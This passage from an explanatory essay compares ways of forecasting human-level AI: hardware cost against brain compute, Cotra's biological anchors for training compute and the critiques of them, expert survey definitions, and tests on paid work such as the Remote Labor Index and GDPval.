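If dendrites push the requirement up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, renting that much computing power at 8-bit precision would cost about $1.8 million an hour. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, within the range AI Impacts had assumed. If rental prices fell at a matching rate, the formula would put the milestone about 25 years away.

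But rental prices have not fallen steadily in recent years. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* listed the B200 at $3.68 an hour, which would have put the high estimate at $82. This index weights providers differently from Sarı's, so the two prices are not strictly comparable. Sarı also found, however, that the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of listings changed over that time. A milestone that depends on price can be reached and then lost if demand for chips grows faster than supply.

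### Memory costs more than arithmetic

The table assumes that a computer can keep its arithmetic units fully busy. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced communication and storage separately, and showed that considering arithmetic alone could be misleading. In 2015, hardware that matched the brain's FLOP/s cost from $2 to $700 billion an hour, depending on the estimate of the brain's compute. Hardware that matched the communication between its neurons cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Enough disk space for the brain's contents cost at most seven cents an hour, but disks are far too slow to supply data to a running model of the brain.

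Fast memory remains expensive. A board of eight B200s holds 1.4 terabytes, so storing the 100 terabytes Moravec estimated for the brain, at one byte per synapse, would take about 570 B200s. Renting them would cost about $4,600 an hour, more than 40 times the human wage, even if the brain needs only 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

Those chips could perform enough arithmetic for about 2,600 such brains, so the cost per brain falls to $1.78 if all of them share the same stored synapses. Thousands of machines that had each learned different things could not share them, because each would need to store its own. It is also unclear whether a human-level system must store a byte per synapse. The figures in the table are best read as the cost of each copy in a large group.

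### The dates Moravec and Kurzweil gave

In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, before 2030. He thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of the time were within a factor of 100 of his brain estimate, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person.

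Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, thought the $1,000 threshold was far too strict. A $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and its work could be worth hundreds of times as much. Grace expected somebody to build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost fell to about $1 million, if not sooner. At a given rate of progress, a budget a thousand times larger makes the date about a decade earlier.

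Moravec's date for the hardware looks about right. At Epoch AI's average price for the end of 2025, $1,000 bought chips that perform about 1.75×10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at 8 bits, or roughly 4×10<sup>13</sup> at the standard 32 bits. Both numbers exceed Moravec's figure, which Grace converts to about 3×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he wrote that cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

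The match is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. Data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so $1,000 buys only a fraction of one. Their high speeds also apply to neural-network arithmetic, not to computing in general. Moravec made this distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

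Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match his brain estimate, 2×10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, by about 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of chips delivered under 1% of that at 8-bit precision. Adjusting for inflation roughly doubles his budget, but the remaining gap is more than fiftyfold and would take about ten more years to close at the recent rate of progress. Renting enough hardware to match his brain estimate costs about $36 an hour, which meets AI Impacts' price threshold but not Kurzweil's own threshold of a $1,000 computer.

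Moravec's predictions about AI itself have a more mixed record. At a time when many AI researchers thought fully intelligent machines were centuries away, he wrote that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. AI did advance very quickly in the 2020s, as he expected, but largely through language models. These hold fluent conversations, a skill close to the social interaction he placed on the peaks, without first mastering physical movement.

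Moravec explained the timing by a shortage of computing power in AI research. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, even as computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment on the essay that Moravec's examples came from fields whose researchers already knew they needed faster computers. Hanson said that other researchers thought their programs were limited by a lack of knowledge, and that Moravec had given no reason to think faster hardware would help them. Moravec answered that intuition needs both fast computers and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. The success of language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text using fast hardware, suggests that this was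 a good answer, but also that Hanson was right to ask about knowledge separately.

### What the hardware criterion can tell a forecaster

Anyone can check hardware against a price list, and an AI developer cannot raise a chip's speed by training a model on the test questions. Chip makers have some room to choose flattering figures. The B200 is rated at 2.25×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and at eight times that with 4-bit numbers, assuming it can skip zeros. But this difference is easy to correct for when the specification sheet states the number format and whether the figure assumes skipped zeros.

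The brain-compute estimate is much harder to correct. At Grace's 2015 prices, a brain's worth of computing cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the estimate. The lowest figure used Moravec's estimate, and Grace calculated that the price of matching hardware had fallen to $100 an hour in about 2009. Carlsmith's later estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would have cost $100 an hour at 2015 prices. If he is right, hardware reached the milestone in about 2015, when there was little sign of human-level AI.

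Grace explained why it would be informative if this milestone passed and human-level AI did not follow. If the brain uses simple methods, human-level AI should arrive soon after developers can afford enough hardware. If it relies on many undiscovered algorithms, the same hardware may achieve very little. Passing the milestone without human-level AI would therefore rule out the view that only hardware matters and weaken similar views. But nobody can be sure the milestone has passed. Someone who believes the brain needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s can say that the hardware is still far too weak, and hardware prices cannot settle the disagreement.

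The criterion also does not require any ability. A warehouse of B200s calculating digits of pi satisfies it as well as one running a capable AI. And it leaves out training, which may require much more computing. Moravec expected factories to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the results.

The price of an ability can also fall much faster than the price of hardware. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with leading models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, while chips improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year in Epoch AI's data. Thompson attributes the fall to competition, better algorithms and better hardware. Over three years, chips alone would make a fixed task about 3 times cheaper, while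 the full trend would make it 125 to 1,000 times cheaper.

### Comparing energy use

Chips can also be compared with the brain by power use, which, unlike price, does not rise with demand for chips. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so at full efficiency it performs about 9×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits for every 20 watts, the power of a brain. Chips have therefore matched the brain if the low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is right. At the middle estimate they need about 220 watts, 11 times the brain's power, and at the high estimate about 1,100 times, before counting cooling and the rest of the server.

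Energy is thus a stricter standard than cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 220 watts costs about two cents an hour, far less than labour, so an employer would have little reason to care about the difference. It would matter a great deal for a battery-powered robot, or for a country that wanted to run a billion such systems.

The result also depends on whether one counts the power used by the brain alone or by the whole body. A brain cannot work without the body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts. Using that figure would narrow the gap at the middle estimate to a factor of about two.

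Measuring energy per task would avoid having to estimate the brain's compute. If a person takes eight hours to do a piece of work, their brain uses 160 watt-hours. A B200 that did the same work in ten minutes at full power would use about 167 watt-hours, nearly the same, even though the chip draws 50 times as much power. But somebody would have to choose the tasks and check that the AI did them as well as the person, so this would no longer be a test of hardware alone.

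## The computation needed to train a human-level system

A computer fast enough to run a human-level system may still be far too slow to train one. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not follow.

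This may be partly because developers now make capable systems by training them. Training takes roughly the computation needed to process one example multiplied by the enormous number of examples. Suppose a model needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to run at human speed and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train. A machine just fast enough to run it at that speed would need 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 30 million years, to train it.

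Moravec had little reason to expect that a system would need a huge separate training phase. In 1988, programmers wrote a chess program, perhaps tuned the values it gave to knights and bishops, and ran it. Yudkowsky points out that such training phases came to seem necessary only after large neural networks became dominant in the field. Forecasters who accepted that they were necessary had to estimate a total amount of computation, in FLOP, whereas Moravec had used a rate, in FLOP/s.

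### Growing up as training

One way to estimate the total is to treat a person's upbringing as the training run. With Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, and 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, the calculation is:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Carlsmith's low and high estimates give 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the B200's median rental price of November 2026, the middle figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs about $1 million at 16-bit precision, if the chips run at full speed throughout.

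This estimate leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, so it wrongly treats a newborn's brain as an untrained network. Engineers' learning methods may also need far more computation than the brain does to learn the same things.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that tried to account for both problems. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone is defined by impact, but she expected it to require roughly human-level ability. Cotra gave six estimates, which she called biological anchors, of the training compute required with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises them as follows.

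| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, 1,000 to 10<sup>6</sup> seconds | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
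| Genome | Brain-scale processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple product above. She raised it partly because human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, and partly because a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, could already produce transformative AI.

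The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search for a working brain. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons have existed for about 2×10<sup>16</sup> seconds, a total of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP equals about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, 65%. They rest on a product of three numbers:

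training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The horizon length is the amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One sentence is enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions about single sentences, but developers of a model that runs a company might have to wait months to learn whether a change helped. METR's similarly named "time horizon" measures how long a task takes a person, not how much data each training signal requires.

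Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that Cotra assumed a model ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for the model being less efficient. That means about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second. Yudkowsky gives her number of training updates as about 10<sup>13</sup>. In the middle of the short range, on a logarithmic scale, the horizon is about 32 seconds, and the product is:

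10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × 32 ≈ 3×10<sup>30</sup> FLOP

A horizon of 32,000 seconds (about nine hours) gives 3×10<sup>33</sup>, and a horizon of 32 million seconds (about a year) gives 3×10<sup>36</sup>. Cotra's full model used ranges for these inputs, and Epoch AI's central estimates are somewhat higher than the simple products.

The number of data points needed depends on the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Cotra assumed that the amount of data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their "Chinchilla" study that it should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need about 250 times as much data under Cotra's assumption and 1,000 times as much under the Chinchilla finding.

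The genome anchor requires far fewer parameters than the brain-scale models. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 million bytes, while those models have about 3×10<sup>14</sup> parameters. Fewer parameters mean fewer data points, but Cotra assumed that each data point would cover several years of experience, much as natural selection can favour a gene only after an animal has lived and reproduced. The longer data points partly offset the computation saved by needing fewer of them.

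Horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty in Cotra's report. Her colleague Karnofsky says the technical reviewers found the report's treatment of task length its most contentious part. Writing an essay takes a person hours, but a model could learn to write one good next sentence and repeat the step. Short horizons may be enough if science and management can be divided into similar steps, but otherwise the computation needed rises by a factor of thousands or millions.

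### From a quantity of computation to a date

Cotra put the price of computing in 2020 at a dollar for 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor would therefore have cost about 3×10<sup>17</sup> dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. She then projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
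- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

For each future year, Cotra compared the amount of computation a developer could afford with the range of amounts that training transformative AI might require. Her model gave a 10% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

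Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from her earlier 15%) and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to about 2040.

Cotra's most important change was to the target, which had been a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because such a model would quickly help to build the rest. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short-horizon training. She gave explicit weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation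 a dollar bought in 2020.

Cotra has continued to find that her forecasts underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who had joined METR by March 2026, judged her January predictions about software engineering "much too conservative". In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisited a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. AI systems had by then proved dozens of specialised theorems. She first counted the prediction as wrong, then decided that the case was more ambiguous.

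### Effective compute and the anchors passed so far

Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, so they are not directly comparable with the FLOP used to train a newer model. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the actual FLOP by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, each FLOP in a 2025 training run achieves as much as 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 FLOP would have in 2020. One can instead divide the threshold by the same factor, so the lifetime anchor of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2020 becomes about 4×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2025.

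Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated that they improved by a factor of three. Training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. The forecasts had implied combined growth of a factor of 3.6 a year.

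The table applies both rates of algorithmic progress to some large models, counting from 2020 to the year of release. The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI, as cited in *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026). The last row extrapolates from GPT-4.5 at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year.

| Model | Training FLOP | Effective FLOP, algorithms improving 3× a year | Effective FLOP, improving 1.3× a year |
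|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10<sup>23</sup> | 3×10<sup>23</sup> | 3×10<sup>23</sup> |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | 4×10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 4×10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | over 10<sup>26</sup> | over 2×10<sup>28</sup> | over 4×10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 5×10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> | 2×10<sup>26</sup> |
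| On trend, late 2026 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 7×10<sup>29</sup> | 5×10<sup>27</sup> |

In 2022, Google trained the language model PaLM with more computation than the simple lifetime estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but PaLM did not come close to human-level ability. GPT-5 used 50 times the estimate and scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where 100% represents an educated adult. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, training with as much computation as a brain performs during an upbringing has not been enough to produce a human-level system.

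Whether models have passed Cotra's higher lifetime anchor depends on the rate used. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 reached it in 2025 at Epoch AI's faster rate, but even the largest models of late 2026 fall short at the rate Cotra assumed. Epoch AI's rate is better supported by evidence for leading models, so they have probably passed the anchor.

None of the six anchors above it has been reached, counting her later language-model anchor at its higher value. Simply multiplying the inputs for a one-second horizon puts that anchor at 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which the late-2026 trend exceeds, but scaling down Epoch AI's short-horizon estimate puts it at about 3×10<sup>30</sup>. The short-horizon anchor is still about 140 times higher than the trend, a gap that would take a little over two years to close at the recent rate of growth.

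Models below the short-horizon anchor can already do a great deal. Karnofsky compared GPT-3 to a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word. By February 2026, according to Alexander, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. He concludes that short horizons cannot be enough for human-level AI, since models have passed the "seconds" stage without reaching it. But he treats Cotra's horizon length as if it were METR's time horizon. A model that learns from short pieces of text may be able to do work that takes hours, and no model has yet had the 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP of effective compute that the short-horizon anchor requires.

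### Why the forecast was late

Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early neural network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they could for a simple image test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which most of the gains had already been made.

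Over six years, effective compute multiplies by about 2,200 if it grows 3.6 times a year, and by 1.5 million if it grows 10.7 times a year. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, with a median date of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030.

By comparison, large errors in the anchors change the date little. If the true requirement is 100 times Cotra's estimate, the date is 3.6 years later at the growth rate she expected and less than two years later at the observed rate. The gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors, a factor of 10<sup>13</sup>, would take about 13 years to cross at the observed rate. These figures assume that growth continues, which becomes harder as training runs take up a larger share of the economy.

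### Does the brain tell us anything about the requirement?

Yudkowsky objects that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much a human-level AI would need from how much the brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the same inference from FLOP looks better only because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

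On this view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but not the other two. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find methods that needed less computation long before anyone trained a brain-sized network for 10<sup>13</sup> updates, so he thought 2050 was too late an estimate. He also distrusted the estimate because forecasters had for decades been placing human-level AI about thirty years away.

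Cotra's report argued that if one expensive route becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one by then. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data or regulation might hold development back, and to underestimate that chance later in the century. Karnofsky defends her method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that it can give a rough upper limit on the date even if nobody ever trains a model in the way it describes.

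Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if the computation-heavy approach would work at all. He mostly suspected that a GPT-style model, scaled up to match Cotra's brain-sized network and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a similar design probably would work, given enough computation and decades to refine it. This is their main disagreement, and it can be tested.

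So far the evidence favours Cotra and Karnofsky. Models have kept improving as training compute has grown, and Alexander finds that the relationship between the two has mostly held. However, Yudkowsky's prediction was about an unchanged design, and developers have changed theirs. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* emphasises the shift to models that spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. The essay counts this shift as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander does not think the shift was a big enough insight to qualify, and doubts that it did much to make Cotra's forecast wrong.

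Yudkowsky also proposed a test of the idea that algorithmic progress is a simple multiplier. If algorithmic progress halves the computation required every two to three years, researchers should be able to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only pre-2017 methods and about twice the computation. They should also be able to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals. He found both implausible because the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers made them deeper. The tenfold variation between tasks is further evidence that no single multiplier exists. The effective-compute figures above are therefore better read as rough positions on a scale than as measurements.

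The watts comparison combines the claim that more training compute produces more capable models with the claim that the brain shows how much is needed. The record since 2020 strongly supports the first claim, but the second has much less support. The simple lifetime estimate was too low, and most of the other anchors are so high that they remain untested. Cotra's date was wrong mainly because of the growth rate it assumed, but correcting that rate does not show that the anchors are right.

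Some forecasters still use effective compute but no longer base their estimates on the human brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model estimates the effective compute needed to reach that point by extrapolating from METR's measurements of the tasks that existing AI models can complete.

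## Doing people's jobs: survey definitions and tests on paid work

The AI Futures Model's milestone is defined by the work a system does, not the computation behind it. Other definitions apply a similar idea to the whole economy, so a system counts as human-level once it can do people's jobs. Forecasts based on these definitions can differ by decades, even though the definitions sound alike.

### What counts as doing people's jobs

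In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. A program would pass the employment test if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The share of these jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. Muehlhauser's vocational exams, one for each important job, were a way to make this test practical.

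A few years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They called this high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The most enthusiastic respondents were researchers who specialised in general intelligence, and they might be inclined to expect it early.

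The later AI Impacts surveys use the same name, HLMI, for a much harder milestone, which requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage.

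OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Definition | Breadth | Cost condition | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people ordinarily do, counted as a share | None | Acceptable work |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | None | At least as good as a typical human |
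| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | Better than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Better than human workers |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | None | Better than humans |

Definitions that use the word "most" don't specify how to count. Suppose AI could do 60 of a country's 100 professions, but those 60 accounted for only a fifth of all wages. The AI would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but, if wages are the measure of economic value, fall far short of OpenAI's. Using "every" avoids this problem, but then a single difficult task can delay the milestone, even if few people do it for a living.

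The standards of comparison are also less clear than they look. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession. A machine that did every job better than people, at twice the price, would meet OpenAI's definition but neither of the two in AI Impacts' surveys.

Some recent definitions use tasks rather than whole jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By this standard, he judges Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. He notes that the standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

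### How the wording changes the forecast

The best evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. All of them had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. One randomly chosen group received the HLMI question, which drew 1,714 usable answers, and another received the question about full automation, which drew 774.

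Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the averaged probability reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the median respondent would give.

On this measure, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour by 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey in the series, also reported a gap between the two, with full automation 122 years away, in about 2138.

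| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups who answered them are unlikely to explain a gap this large, especially one that appeared in three surveys.

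Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say they do not know which is right. Their results allow a rough check of some of these explanations.

Expected disruption alone probably doesn't explain why respondents forecast full automation later than HLMI. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those who answered the other question may have been allowing for wars or bans. But respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 was probably near 30%, while full automation had only a 10% chance by then. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to think there was about a two-in-three chance of it derailing AI within 14 years, and it is hard to believe that many did.

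Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Most often they named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), many of whom do work with their hands. Respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, but to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals only in 22. The difficulty of physical work may explain a few late forecasts, but most of these researchers do not seem to have expected manual work to be automated last.

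Respondents may also have taken the full-automation question to be about when employers would actually replace people, even though the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing about definitions read it that way, some of the 774 respondents probably did too.

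The order of the questions is harder to rule out. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of such a job may give a later date than somebody who has only read the words "every task". Asking the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question would test this. For now, question order and confusion with adoption look like the most plausible explanations.

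The estimates also depend on the answer format. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because they did not know which was more accurate. The fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, or 2073, so for respondents who used that format, a date such as 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

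None of this establishes which date is closer to the truth, but the researchers seem to have underestimated how soon AI could do intellectual work. They estimated that AI was 22 years away from proving publishable theorems. About three years later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

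The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. It therefore predates most of the published results on paid work.

### The Remote Labor Index

Surveys ask when machines will be able to do people's work. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how much of that work AI systems can already do by giving them work that someone was paid to do or would normally be paid to do.

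The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a total of 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers. That is an average of $600 per project. The work includes architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work a paid professional delivered.

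Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

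Part of this rise came from the harness rather than from better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The scores therefore reflect both the model and its harness.

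The results also bear on cost, which is part of the HLMI definition. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average human price. If a customer paid $150 for every attempt, each usable result would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, or about $360 at 41.3%. Many attempts would cost less than the full budget, and the projects that AI completes may be cheaper than average. But neither figure includes paying somebody to check which results are usable.

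That checking is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. The judge ranked models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the progress of the new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current agents are weak at using 3D software.

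### GDPval and Epoch AI's own tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers more occupations than the Remote Labor Index. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to design tasks like those in their own jobs. The tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine economic sectors. In one task, the AI acts as a police firearms training coordinator who must write a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

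Experts in the relevant occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

The same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

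A third approach, proposed in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, is to choose tasks that people in a job do regularly and check from time to time how well AI does them. The Epoch AI researcher who proposed this tried it with his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task.

Epoch AI then expanded the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

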